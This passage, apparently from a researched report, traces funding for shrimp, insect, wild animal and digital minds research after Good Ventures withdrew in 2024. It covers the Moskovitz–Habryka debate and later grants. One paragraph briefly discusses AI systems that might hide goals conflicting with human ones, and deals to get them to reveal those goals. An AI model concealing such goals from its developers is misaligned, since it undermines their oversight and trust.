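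Moskovitz also wanted donors to share the costs, and he hoped to see everything that Good Ventures dropped "funded by a more diverse group of actors". More donors would mean more people to make the decisions, defend them and persuade the public, as well as more money. He had believed this was starting to happen when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX became a source of large gifts to effective altruist causes. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, he was again by far the largest donor.

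### Digital minds and the withdrawn remark

Low conviction is a weaker explanation for the decision on digital minds. Moskovitz wrote that he did not mean to argue against the work and saw digital minds "as within the circle of moral concern". As he understood it, the field did not yet need much money. He hoped the field would find a funder who would also take on the intellectual and public side, because Good Ventures was already "more than fully occupied with AI Safety".

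Moskovitz had earlier given a different reason. Habryka had guessed that the founders disliked work that hurt their reputation or was "weird" in ways that might harm them in other ways. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, though he thought the harm fell on the whole movement. He wrote that digital minds work primed people to think that AI safety worries depended on machines becoming conscious, as in "Terminator scenarios", when that was only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

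He then retracted the remark because readers had "universally misunderstood" what he thought he was affirming. He had taken Habryka's phrase about other costs to extend beyond reputation, but readers thought he was admitting to a concern only about publicity. His retraction therefore doesn't say that digital minds research leaves public understanding of AI safety unharmed. It would also be unfair to quote the remark as his settled reason, though at least one copy of his profile shows it without the retraction.

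The remark does point to a risk that insect research doesn't carry. Good Ventures was one of the largest funders of AI safety, so any confusion between "AI might be dangerous" and "AI might be conscious" would damage a field on which it spent far more than on digital minds. If that was part of the reason for the withdrawal, digital minds research lost funding partly because it was close to a field the donors cared about. Nobody in the exchange produced a survey or experiment showing that the confusion occurs. One commenter reported that his educated friends found spending on the welfare of future AI minds strange and often objectionable, which is weak evidence of a different problem.

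### Where the farm animal money went

Some readers took the announcement to mean that Good Ventures was cutting animal work to pay for AI work. A reply on the forum said that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing and that money meant for the abandoned strategies would go to other farm animal work. It also said that some of the areas the foundation was leaving or not entering were related to AI.

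Rethink Priorities (2024) lends this some support, reporting in its strategy update that Open Philanthropy would keep up "the same level of funding for our core farmed animal work", excluding projects on invertebrates and wild animals. This is one grantee's account, and it describes planned funding rather than actual spending. Still, it matches what Moskovitz wrote about insects, chickens, cows and pigs. The money withdrawn from shrimp welfare was meant for other farmed animals rather than for digital minds research.

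The change neither strengthened nor weakened Simnegar's argument from the previous year, which was about the split between people and animals. It shifted money within the animal share towards species whose sentience few people doubt. A donor who thinks the next dollar does more for shrimp than for hens would count this as a loss, even though the animal total stayed the same.

### Objections

Habryka had a stake in the dispute because his own organisation had also lost Good Ventures' support. He suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought the founders did not consider the areas valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. Moskovitz replied, "I generally believe they are all valuable (in expectation anyway)." His comments on insects suggest that Habryka was partly right. Moskovitz lacked conviction about some areas, but he had been thinking about insects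 for years and did not attribute his doubts to a lack of briefings.

Habryka cared more about intellectual integrity. He thought people working on a problem as hard as AI risk must be free to follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion, and that a funder who rules out some conclusions in advance will get worse research. He wrote that a community that tries to control artificial minds without asking whether they matter morally had "pretty seriously lost its path". He also thought "blacklist" described the policy better than "focus", because Lightcone could not receive a grant even though it worked on AI safety, which remained a priority.

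Moskovitz agreed with the principle but not with how rationalists practised it. He wrote that their tolerance had become "a kind of purity test", which welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held one contrarian view that was true. He accepted that broad exclusions were blunt but said he had needed them. He answered the charge that he was failing to act with integrity by saying that he had never expected to live by Habryka's values and was trying to "get back into integrity with my own".

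This reply is a stronger argument against funding Lightcone than against funding digital minds research. A donor can reasonably refuse to pay for events whose speakers he loathes. But whether an AI system can suffer is a research question, and Moskovitz agreed it was legitimate. His case for leaving it to others depended on other funders being willing to pay for the research.

Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about whether other large donors would step in. Habryka argued that unusual work on subjects such as wild animals, invertebrates and uploaded minds had attracted the other large donors, including Jed McCaleb, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and that dropping this work would drive such people away. Moskovitz doubted that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy, and thought that a less off-putting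 movement might have attracted many more. Neither offered evidence beyond his own impressions. McCaleb's Navigation Fund soon replaced much of the lost funding for animal work, which fits both Habryka's view of what attracts such donors and Moskovitz's hope that they would take over.

Another commenter checked the publicity argument against the news and found that most of the hostile coverage of effective altruism over the previous year had concerned FTX, billionaire philanthropy and AI risk. Good Ventures was still funding AI risk, while the areas it had dropped had attracted hardly any hostile coverage. Moskovitz conceded that plenty of negative attention would continue and said he came from the "less is less" school. He was in effect betting that each extra controversial field adds some risk, even if it has caused no trouble so far. The press record can't disprove that, but it suggests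 that reputation alone would have been a poor guide to what to cut, as Moskovitz repeatedly insisted.

One commenter drew a further objection from the history of animal advocacy. Other groups were already running corporate campaigns for chickens and promoting meat substitutes when effective altruists arrived with money, the commenter argued, whereas stunning shrimp before slaughter found funders only because some people were willing to take odd ideas seriously. The commenter added that wild animal welfare began as a risky subject, but Wild Animal Initiative now looked to outsiders like an ordinary scientific group. If so, the pain of backing a strange field comes mostly at the beginning, and Good Ventures left after enduring much of it.

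Others debated whether digital minds research could wait, though Moskovitz did not give this as a reason for the withdrawal. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, thought that little or no AI suffering would occur before AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), that early mistakes would not become permanent afterwards, and that people would by then have much better tools for studying the question. Vasco Grilo, who often writes about animal welfare, answered that people could once have postponed work on farm animal welfare in the same way, and that factory farming is now hard to undo because so many people eat its products. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought Gooen's first claim was about 75% likely to be true, which he did not find very reassuring. He also worried that "after AGI" might mean two chaotic years in which vast numbers of digital minds already existed.

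Greenblatt also saw a safety benefit in the research. If researchers learned what AI systems want, developers might offer the systems something in return for revealing that their goals conflict with human ones. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that this would work, because a system would suspect a trick and developers would find it easier to fake an offer than to make an honest one credible. Good Ventures treated digital minds as competing with AI safety for its attention, but on Greenblatt's view, some of the research would have served both.

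### What the grantees lost

Good Ventures did not cancel grants it had already promised, and the larger groups had between one and two years of funding left. New York University's wild animal programme had money until August 2025, the Shrimp Welfare Project until the end of 2025 and Wild Animal Initiative until June 2026. One commenter had warned against leaving too fast, comparing the situation to a mass layoff, where people need more notice because everyone is looking for a new job at once.

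Wild Animal Initiative was receiving about $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy under its 2023 grant. Several people had assured the group that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective. The group's other income had fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023, so it could not expect existing supporters to cover the gap. It had also been counting on Open Philanthropy to give more to New York University and to support a few new projects, perhaps including a field trial of birth control for city rats.

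Wild Animal Initiative expected most of the cuts to fall on outside scientists. It had been giving them $1 million to $2 million a year and thought about $300,000, spread over three to ten projects, was enough to keep researchers interested. It later guessed that it would cut this funding by 50% to 80% and keep most or all of its staff, even after The Navigation Fund promised to extend its support to the end of 2026. It did not want to depend on a single donor again.

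The Shrimp Welfare Project was even more exposed. It reported in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that Open Philanthropy supplied 80% to 90% of its funding. Shrimp welfare had been an obvious gap for a large donor to fill, and Open Philanthropy had become almost the only one funding it. In early 2024 the charity was well funded, but one decision by Open Philanthropy could have removed nearly all the money in the field.

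Insect science lost smaller sums, but at a bad time. *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science* (Fischer, Waldhorn and abrahamrowe, 2024) announced the launch of the Arthropoda Foundation on 14 June, the month of the withdrawal. According to the post, field-building over the previous year had set up university laboratories that could do the key studies, but money for those studies was "now uncertain". The post does not name Good Ventures, but the foundation later explained that Open Philanthropy had funded several of the scientists and that the foundation had not yet replaced all the money.

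A laboratory can't easily wait for a new donor, because a professor has to commit to a graduate student who starts next year and finishes two years later. Fischer and colleagues thought they could usefully spend about $100,000 a year at first, and a master's student in the United States often cost less than $35,000 a year. Both amounts are tiny compared with the $29 million ceiling on the whole withdrawal.

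Rethink Priorities lost support for both animal and digital minds research. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. Its shrimp research in that period found that about half of farmed shrimp die before they reach slaughter age, so better slaughter methods can't help them. The Navigation Fund had agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but Rethink Priorities described its work on other invertebrates and on wild animals as "at severe risk without additional support". It wanted to raise $920,000 to keep its animal team of nine for at least another year. The projects it hoped to fund included a $50,000 study of how farms could improve shrimps' lives and $100,000 of experiments on less painful pesticides.

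Wild Animal Initiative differed on one detail, writing that Rethink Priorities had not been receiving Open Philanthropy money for its wild animal programme. Rethink Priorities described invertebrates and wild animals together, so both statements could be true if nearly all the money went to invertebrates. The combined description is therefore not enough evidence to count part of the lost funding as wild animal funding.

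The loss for digital minds is harder to measure. In its reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Rethink Priorities wrote that the change had also "resulted in a loss of significant funding for digital sentience". The writer called this "my albeit speculative estimation" and gave no amount. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments. The loss was probably real, since staff at Open Philanthropy had wanted to explore the area and Rethink Priorities was one of the few organisations ready to do the work. But nobody had yet made the grants, so the loss does not appear in any grant database.

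## Money for fish, shrimp, insect and wild animal research since mid-2024

After June 2024, Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could still fund work on fish, but not on shrimp, crabs, insects or wild animals. Fish work has kept a large, steady funder. Work on the other animals has depended heavily on The Navigation Fund, which promised support only until the end of 2026, and on smaller donors who mostly give tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars at a time.

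### Fish

Open Philanthropy recommended at least four fish grants in the second half of 2024, worth about $1.1 million in all. The largest gave fair-fish €500,000 (about $518,000) over two years for research and work with the fish industry, according to Longterm Wiki's *fair-fish international association*. Longterm Wiki also records $330,157 for Ethical Seafood Research to demonstrate electrical stunning and publish guidance for tilapia farms in Egypt. The Aquatic Life Institute received $114,420 to evaluate seafood certifiers' welfare standards and work with them on improvements, according to Longterm Wiki's *Aquatic Life Institute*. The remaining $150,000 went to a group working in Europe. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Aquaculture Progress* calls this an "experimental" grant, which staff vet less thoroughly because they want to learn about new approaches.

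Since changing its name, Coefficient Giving has given The Center for Responsible Seafood $1.1 million over two years to continue research it began funding about seven years earlier. A humane stun has to take effect at once. Global Seafood Alliance's *A $1.1M grant from Coefficient Giving advances animal welfare research* reports that the earlier research found that some producers stun their fish but don't consistently meet this standard across species.

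In February 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced an open call for technology to reduce fish suffering during capture and slaughter. It expected to spend about $7 million, nearly three times its 2017 grant to the Humane Slaughter Association, and said it could spend more if the proposals were good enough.

The case for the call rests on how many fish people kill and how few they stun first. Producers slaughter over 100 billion farmed fish a year, and Coefficient Giving estimates that they reliably stun about 0.5% of them, or roughly 500 million, nearly all salmon. Fishing crews also kill more than a trillion wild fish a year, most of which suffocate in air or in tanks with little oxygen. Even ice slurry, which the call describes as a "middling option", is unavailable at sea.

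Existing stunners are also less reliable than people had thought. Fish differ so much in size and skull structure that a machine designed for one species may fail on another, and recent studies suggest that an electrical stun wears off sooner than expected in several commercially important species. *Killing Farmed Fishes Humanely Remains An Unsolved Problem* (Cant, 2026) describes a review that found serious welfare problems with every stunning method for farmed fish, from stressful handling beforehand to the risk that fish regain consciousness before they die. Buying more of today's machines would therefore not be enough, which supports Coefficient Giving's decision to fund new designs.

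Applicants had to propose a method that makes fish insensible instantly and for a long time, ideally permanently. The effect had to be verifiable, and the method had to be usable on a commercial scale. The call favoured equipment for boats with little power or space, methods for small wild fish that crews catch in bulk, and alternatives to electrical stunning on farms. It allowed improvements to the steps before slaughter if they could plausibly help hundreds of millions of fish. The money could fund work from exploratory research up to an advanced prototype working in realistic conditions.

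Letters of intent were due on 1 July 2026. Up to 125 applicants who met a minimum standard could each receive $4,000, whether or not they later won a grant, for a maximum of $500,000 in total. Coefficient Giving invited full proposals in October and promised final decisions by 31 December. As of November 2026 it had named no winners, so the $7 million should count as planned spending, not grants.

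The call is based on the assumption that fish can suffer, so none of this money is for finding out whether they can. Bollard described the remaining problem as "a solvable engineering challenge". Engineers will still have to show that a stunned fish is insensible, perhaps by recording its brain activity, and biologists may learn something from the results. But these tests compare conscious fish with unconscious ones, so someone who doubts that fish are ever conscious would learn little from them. The planned sum is about seven times the Queen Mary grant for research on animal sentience, so counting it as sentience research would greatly distort the comparison with digital minds.

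Smaller funders have mostly supported practical fish work too. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities and makes grants, reported four such grants totalling $140,000 in *Announcing Our Latest Movement Grants Disbursement* (2025). These included $50,000 for a study of what happens to farmed fish just before slaughter and $20,000 for investigations of Scottish salmon farms. The EA Animal Welfare Fund gave $50,000 to a campaign to include fish welfare in Chilean aquaculture law and, according to EA Funds, $60,000 to a fish welfare programme in eight African countries.

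### The Navigation Fund's commitment

The Navigation Fund offered temporary funding for work on the animals that Open Philanthropy had to drop. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, reported in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024) that the fund had made a non-binding commitment to support every recurring grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund, from the end of each group's existing grant until the end of 2026.

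| Grantee | End of existing Open Philanthropy grant | The Navigation Fund's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| New York University's wild animal programme | August 2025 | About $200,000 a year for a year and a half |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | End of 2025 | About one year of funding, amount undisclosed |
| Wild Animal Initiative | June 2026 | About $1 million |
| Rethink Priorities' insect work | Undisclosed | Support through 2026, amount undisclosed |

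The commitment kept existing groups running but did not replace the funding growth they had expected. Open Philanthropy had been increasing and diversifying its wild animal funding since 2019, while The Navigation Fund planned no further grants for wild animals until at least 2027.

The fund was to decide in late 2026 whether to continue through 2027, and then to reconsider each year. Meyer Shorb thought in 2024 that it would probably renew Wild Animal Initiative's grant for 2027 but probably not for 2028. He had seen encouraging signs, but wild animals had not been a priority for the fund before the withdrawal, and its clear priorities for farm animals suggested that it was wary of funding too many areas. No decision had become public by early December 2026, less than a month before the commitment was due to end.

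Whether The Navigation Fund wants these fields among its lasting commitments probably matters more than whether it can afford them. At Open Philanthropy's old rates, a year's support would cost about $2 million for Wild Animal Initiative, $1 million for the Shrimp Welfare Project and $200,000 for New York University. Together, that is about a twentieth of the more than $60 million the fund now gives each year, though it leaves out the undisclosed sum for insects.

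### Shrimp and crabs

The Shrimp Welfare Project had relied on Open Philanthropy for nearly all its money, yet by late 2025 it reported no funding gap. According to *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B ambition* (2025), it planned to spend about 90% of its budget on humane slaughter, mainly by giving producers electrical stunners and helping them use the equipment. It had secured commitments for 24 stunners, which it expected to help about 4.5 billion shrimp a year.

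That figure doesn't show how many shrimp the machines spare from pain. When a reader asked how sure the charity was that a stunner worked on a given share of shrimp, it replied that effectiveness varied significantly with the species, equipment and working practices, and declined to give a number. Shrimp may suffer when producers carry them to the stunner in a net, and they may wake up if the ice they go into afterwards is badly prepared. The charity first concentrated on persuading companies to adopt the technology, but during 2025 it decided it needed to do more research and supervise every installation. It thought this might be its main focus in 2026, even if that meant installing stunners more slowly.

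The charity still thought its slaughter programme could spend another $5 million to $10 million. One idea was to develop equipment for one large exporting country, since some produce about 100 billion shrimp a year. The charity set aside about 10% of its budget for exploratory projects, including work on farming in China and on wild-caught shrimp. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated that the charity's small programme for Indian farmers prevented about six times as much suffering per dollar as the stunners. The charity was turning that programme into a separate organisation, partly because the stunning work overshadowed it.

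The EA Animal Welfare Fund has backed shrimp campaigns aimed at retailers as well as work on farms. According to *AWF's Plan to Deploy $20M+ to Scale Impact for Billions of Animals* (2025), $290,000 of the fund's early funding launched campaigns that won shrimp welfare commitments from six large European retailers in ten months. In the second half of 2025, the fund recommended another $148,000 for the International Council for Animal Welfare to continue shrimp campaigns through 2026. A partner organisation paid for that grant, so the fund's payment total excludes it.

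The fund itself paid Rethink Priorities $214,678 for a programme leader and a flexible budget for work on shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals. It also gave Crustacean Compassion $137,000 for two years of campaigning, mainly for binding British slaughter standards that would ban boiling crabs and lobsters alive. These two grants made up 37% of the $944,428 that the fund paid out in those six months, but the share spent on invertebrates may be lower because some of the Rethink Priorities money may go to wild animal work.

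The fund's budget may grow. Its three-year plan called for at least $20 million in grants, but when it published the plan, it was $11.6 million short of what it wanted for 2026. The $20 million would also cover hens and other farm animals, not only neglected species.

In 2025 Farmed Animal Funders, a network of larger donors, also ran a six-month circle for people interested in fish, shrimp and other aquatic animals. Its report *Beneath the Surface* puts the circle's grants at over $1.5 million and says that aquatic animals receive 11% of the world's philanthropic money for farmed animals. The circle supported nine or ten organisations (Farmed Animal Funders gives both figures). The work it paid for included developing a cheaper shrimp stunner and a prototype stunner for crabs and lobsters, welfare training for shrimp farmers in Southeast Asia, and research by Rethink Priorities on what campaigners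 should ask of producers next, after stunning.

The network did not publish how much each group received, so the $1.5 million cannot be split between fish and shrimp. Adding it to other funders' totals could count some grants twice. For example, the circle's grantees include an unnamed group that lobbies to protect freshwater animals, and Animal Charity Evaluators lists a $20,000 grant to an unnamed group with almost the same description.

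Good Ventures' withdrawal from shrimp work split similar research at the Center for Responsible Seafood between two funders. Coefficient Giving gave the center $1.1 million to study the slaughter of fish, while the EA Animal Welfare Fund gave it $117,000 for an ice slurry trial on shrimp. EA Funds says the trial is taking place in India with a leading crustacean welfare laboratory. Coefficient Giving might have funded the trial if Good Ventures had kept shrimp in the programme.

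The trial could also affect the case for a campaign funded by the aquatic circle to make European retailers ban killing shrimp in ice slurry. The campaigners are asking companies to change before this research is finished. If it shows that properly prepared slurry stuns shrimp, the case for a complete ban would be weaker, though electrical stunning may still be better and most farms may prepare slurry badly. The Shrimp Welfare Project regards good slurry as preferable to suffocation where stunning isn't feasible.

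### Insects

Money for insect research is harder to trace. The Navigation Fund's support for Rethink Priorities may be the largest contribution, but neither organisation has disclosed the amount. The Arthropoda Foundation explained its purpose more fully than most funders do.

Fischer and colleagues argued that ordinary science funders would not pay for studies of insect welfare, while donors in effective altruism preferred advocacy. A donor could give directly to a university, but would first have to judge which studies were worthwhile. The university would also keep part of the gift as overhead, and the gift might be too small to fund a whole project. The foundation could pool small gifts, use its volunteer board to vet projects, and reimburse many costs directly. Fischer expected that it could eventually grant two or three times its initial $100,000 a year.

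When a reader asked why the funder would not also pay for policy work, Fischer answered that experiments were especially hard to fund and that the industry could not improve its practices without them. Tom Bry-Chevalier, who was writing a paper on insect farming, supported the second point. He had found almost no welfare studies of the species that farms raise, such as the black soldier fly, and very little on good rearing conditions or less harmful ways to kill the insects.

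Another reader, Henry Howard, thought anyone who took insects seriously would have to conclude that almost nothing matters except mites and nematodes (tiny worms that live in soil in enormous numbers). Abraham Rowe, one of the foundation's founders, answered that concern for a fly doesn't commit anyone to concern for a nematode. An adult black soldier fly has about a thousand times as many neurons as a nematode, and there is much less evidence that nematodes have experiences. He thought roughly no money should go to nematodes.

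Rowe's position makes sense for a donor who is willing to set aside beings for which the evidence is very weak. But if a donor multiplies even a tiny expected capacity for suffering by the number of nematodes, the total can still be huge. Vasco Grilo made such a calculation a year later and estimated that the combined welfare of soil nematodes was negative and about 296,000 times as large as that of humans. A donor who accepts this method would need some other reason to stop at insects, such as not knowing how to help nematodes.

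Rowe also disputed Howard's suggestion that the subject had no practical use. The European insect industry's lobby group had published welfare guidelines before anyone close to effective altruism seriously engaged with the issue, and retailers such as Asos already had commitments based on insect welfare. The foundation has since begun to support shrimp research too, with a first deadline for proposals of 15 January 2026.

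Animal Charity Evaluators divided its insect money between research and advocacy. In mid-2025 it gave $50,000 to an unnamed organisation that supports insect welfare research and $25,000 to Eurogroup for Animals for work against the expansion of insect farming in Europe. A later round, reported in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our latest Movement Grant Recipients*, included $55,000 for the Society for the Protection of Insects, which lobbies for laws that would make insect farming more expensive. The research grant was less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave to fair-fish.

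### Wild animals

In 2024 Meyer Shorb thought Wild Animal Initiative would probably have to cut its spending by about 40%, from roughly $4 million a year to $2.4 million. But its 2025 budget was $3.77 million, according to *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* (2025), and the group was $267,000 short of its $4.1 million target for 2026. The EA Animal Welfare Fund had given it $300,000 in May 2025, citing Open Philanthropy's departure as one reason the grant would make a difference. The group had also won its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism and wanted to hire a fundraiser to find more, but it still depended on a few large donors.

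Outside scientists lost some funding. In June 2026 Wild Animal Initiative awarded $727,658 to 13 projects, according to its *13 new research grants awarded* (2026). Before the withdrawal, it had been giving outside scientists $1 million to $2 million a year. If it makes no other research grants in 2026, the reduction is 27% to 64%, which overlaps with the 50% to 80% that the group had predicted.

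About 400 researchers or teams had expressed interest, so roughly one in thirty received a grant. Many proposals may have been weak or outside the group's remit. Even so, the main constraint seemed to have changed. In 2021 the obvious worry was that such a young field had too few scientists to spend a large grant quickly, but by 2026 a shortage of money seemed the more immediate limit.

Most of Wild Animal Initiative's grant money has gone to research on vertebrates. In late 2025, a staff member told Vasco Grilo that it had granted $4.9 million for research on vertebrates, including fish, and $0.46 million for research on invertebrates. Research on invertebrates had received less than 9% of the total, although they make up the vast majority of wild animals.

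The group said that this comparison missed much of what the group's work was for. Many of its projects develop methods or tools that researchers could later use on other species, so it suggested that donors consider whether its work would help scientists take invertebrates seriously in the long run. It was also receiving a growing number of strong proposals on invertebrates and fish, and its support for invertebrate projects was 1.85 times as high in the previous two years as in its first two.

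The June 2026 grants are evidence that this support is growing. Five of the 13 projects concern invertebrates, and they received $211,280, or 29% of the money. The largest of the five, at the University of Lincoln, will measure signs of stress in cockroaches, crickets and carrion beetles, including movements and fat reserves. The researchers will compare these signs with tests of whether an insect treats an ambiguous cue as promising or threatening, since animals in a bad state tend to expect the worse outcome. They will then try the most practical measures on wild beetles.

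The argument about transferable methods is weaker for some projects than for others. The round's largest grant, $180,000, will fund research on whether the calls of tropical frogs reveal stress or infection. If the research succeeds, the method could work for thousands of frog species, but it would be of little use for studying beetles. A method for measuring stress in three kinds of insect is more likely to help researchers study other insects. Species counts are therefore still useful to a donor who cares mainly about invertebrates, even if they miss some of the benefits of building a research field.

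One of the smaller projects, at $49,476, comes closest to sentience research. Scientists at the University of Bristol will develop tests of how pond snails and garden snails respond to punishments and rewards, and whether these affect the snails in ways that matter for their welfare. The other invertebrate projects mostly look for signs of good or poor welfare.

New York University's programme has also received a new grant of $150,000 over two years from Animal Charity Evaluators, for a laboratory on wildlife and local development. This is $75,000 a year, well below the roughly $200,000 a year The Navigation Fund was providing.

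Five wild animal welfare groups estimate that they could use a combined $3.16 million to $8.23 million in extra funding in 2027, with the largest share at Wild Animal Initiative (Katz and colleagues, 2026, *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding*). The estimates cover only work at least 75% as cost-effective as each group's best existing programme. Wild Animal Initiative had already described projects costing another $3.1 million, including research fellowships, university hubs and preparations for a competition to develop birth control for rodents.

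The groups produced these estimates themselves and had an incentive to estimate high. Rethink Priorities checked that they used a consistent method but did not verify the figures, and its own animal welfare department was one of the five groups. On the other hand, two organisations declined to take part, and the total leaves out groups that don't exist yet.

Katz and colleagues also discussed creating a fund solely for wild animals. It could attract donors who have little interest in farming, and it would protect the field if a general animal fund changed its priorities. But it would need staff, and existing funds might be able to cover a funding gap of $3 million to $8 million. The new fund might also lead other funders to conclude that they no longer needed to give.

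### Funds for AI's effects on animals

In 2026 some donors began to fund work on how AI might affect animals. AI could help companies farm fish or insects more intensively, for instance, or speed up research on meat substitutes. This work is separate from AI welfare, which concerns possible harms and benefits to the AI systems themselves.

The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute contributed to a pooled fund that took applications until 30 April 2026. It supported practical research, AI training and tools for animal advocates, and coordination among advocacy groups. The organisers believed they could spend about $500,000 well and were still looking for up to $200,000.

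Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers distribute other people's donations, announced a larger and faster fund led by Marcus Abramovitch, an animal welfare donor who has also made AI safety grants. The fund sought an initial $2 million by 15 May 2026 and planned to make grants of $25,000 to $150,000 within a week of an application. Abramovitch wanted to support tests of whether AI models encourage harm to animals, and sample texts on animal welfare that AI companies could add to the documents that guide their systems' behaviour. He would also consider unusually good animal projects unrelated to AI.

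The two targets total $2.5 million, more than three times what Wild Animal Initiative awarded to scientists in June 2026, but they do not show how much the funds have given. Earlier grants on this subject were much smaller. In 2025, Animal Charity Evaluators gave Rethink Priorities $35,198 to study how AI may affect farmed animals, particularly fish and shrimp, in regions where farming is intensifying quickly.

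### Whether Good Ventures has returned

Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving has publicly said that Good Ventures will again fund work on invertebrates or wild animals. When Good Ventures relaxed some restrictions in October 2025, the announcement mentioned digital minds, right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future, but not animals. Later that year, Wild Animal Initiative still described Open Philanthropy as having left its field.

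The University of Stirling's *Critical Advances in Insect Welfare Research and Academic Field-Building* lists £107,397 from "Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy)" for a project with the University of Indianapolis. This may not be an exception to the withdrawal, because the entry has no date and the university could have updated the funder's name on an earlier grant. The entry also doesn't identify the original donor.

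That last point matters more than it did in 2024, because Good Ventures' restrictions apply only to its own money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation more than doubled the funding it directed from other donors in 2025 and wanted to stay willing to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. It could therefore recommend a shrimp or insect grant to another donor even if Good Ventures didn't change its mind.

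## Money for digital minds research since mid-2024

Good Ventures ruled out funding digital minds research in June 2024 and became open to funding it again sixteen months later. In between, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund issued a joint call for proposals, and Eleos AI, a new charity, began assessing some of Anthropic's models before release. Funding for digital minds research is harder to trace than funding for work on shrimp or wild animals, because the funders have published the terms of their calls but hardly any of their awards.

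### Eleos AI

The US tax authority recognised Eleos as a charity in July 2024, a month after Good Ventures withdrew, according to Holdings' *Eleos Ai Research Inc*. The group's first tax return, reproduced on the nonprofit data site Siviq, shows income of $762,250 for 2024, all but $250 of it from donations. Eleos spent $299,995 and had $462,255 left at the end of the year. The 2024 budget of about $300,000 listed in some databases is therefore its spending, and donors gave about two and a half times as much.

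Staff costs made up 84% of the spending. The largest other costs were $19,943 in management fees and $11,023 for coworking space. If Eleos did all of this spending in the second half of the year, its remaining money would have lasted about nine months at the same rate.

Eleos's tax return is a poor guide to the group's size. It lists zero employees but $224,897 in wages. One schedule counts the $762,000 in donations twice, once as gifts and once as receipts from activities such as sales, which doubles the total to $1,524,000.

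The public copy of the return omits donors' names. Granted AI, a site that collects grant notices, lists Eleos and Rethink Priorities among Macroscopic's past grantees but gives no amount for either. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, Anthropic supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, the 2024 report by Eleos and Jeff Sebo's centre at New York University. The newsletter doesn't specify whether that support was money, or whether any of it went to Eleos.

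Since 2024, the evidence of growth has come from hiring and events rather than financial accounts. In 2025, Eleos hired people from OpenAI and the University of Oxford, held a workshop for about 30 leading thinkers in the field and organised a conference in Berkeley. Will, Mitch and colleagues reported in the newsletter's June 2026 issue that Eleos had an executive director, a managing director, a chief scientist and a senior research lead, and was planning a second conference. It was also looking for research scientists and a head of operations.

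Eleos' advertisement for the scientists, *Research Scientist*, offered $201,634 to $428,982 a year. The bottom of that range is two thirds of what Eleos spent in all of 2024, and the top is well above that year's total spending. Eleos wanted people with a record of machine learning research, whom AI companies also want, so it probably couldn't pay much less. Fischer and colleagues had put the cost of a master's student in insect science at under $35,000 a year, so the lowest salary Eleos advertised would pay for nearly six such students for a year. A dollar therefore buys fewer hours of research on AI than on insects, although a student and a senior scientist do different work.

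Other groups also found funding. Rethink Priorities had reported losing significant funding for digital sentience in 2024, but it launched an AI Cognition Initiative in 2025 and developed a model for estimating the probability that an AI system is conscious. Good Ventures' withdrawal may have slowed this work, but it continued. Conscium, a private company, provided the initial funding for PRISM, a nonprofit that holds workshops and produces a podcast on machine consciousness. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had published research on digital minds, closed in 2025.

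### The 2025 consortium

On 28 May 2025 Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages grants at Longview, announced a Digital Sentience Consortium with Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund. Applicants had six weeks to apply. The Digital Minds Newsletter described the consortium's funding call as the first large one specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

The consortium offered one- or two-year research fellowships to people with a doctorate, or equivalent experience, in computer science, neuroscience or another technical field, and to a few exceptional lawyers and social scientists. Fellows at universities would receive a salary of $55,000 to $100,000 a year, plus another 10% for research costs. Fellows whom the funders paid directly would receive $80,000 to $125,000 and pay for their own health insurance and travel from that amount.

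Longview Philanthropy read applicants' research plans mainly to judge the applicants, and told them it did not want to fund specific proposals. Wild Animal Initiative and the Arthropoda Foundation choose projects instead. Funding people makes sense when nobody knows which methods will work, since a fellow can drop a failing idea without asking permission. But it makes the results harder to check, because the fellow has not promised any particular study.

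A second track paid living costs for graduate students, AI researchers, people planning to start a nonprofit and others who wanted to spend a few months moving into the field. The third funded what the consortium called applied work, which included new organisations, new programmes at existing ones, conferences, studies of public opinion and research on how governments might treat AI systems that have preferences. Longview also offered new organisations free operational support.

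Freitas-Groff gave his reasons in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. He had thought for years that the area was badly neglected, but until recently he had seen little to fund except philosophy, and he was not sure philosophy would make much progress. By 2025 he saw practical research to fund. Researchers could compare an AI system's design with what existing theories of consciousness require. They could also test whether a model reports its internal states accurately, which might be informative even if they had not first chosen a theory.

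He did think the neglect was extreme, with only a few dozen people working on these questions full-time. He also thought society might be about to create many systems whose nature nobody understood. Early decisions about them could last, he thought, because later AI systems might descend directly from today's models, and because laws and political institutions can survive for a long time. Past societies had been badly wrong about whose interests counted, and he took this as a reason for caution even when he couldn't say exactly what the mistake would be.

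The argument about lasting decisions resembles Bollard's case for acting early on insect farming, but Freitas-Groff could not point to a history like that of chicken or fish farming. Ozzie Gooen had also doubted that early mistakes about digital minds would last. Still, there was some sign that lawmakers would not wait for the science. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported bills to ban legal personhood for AI in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington. If a ban passed, advocates would have to win a vote to repeal it instead of merely preventing a vote.

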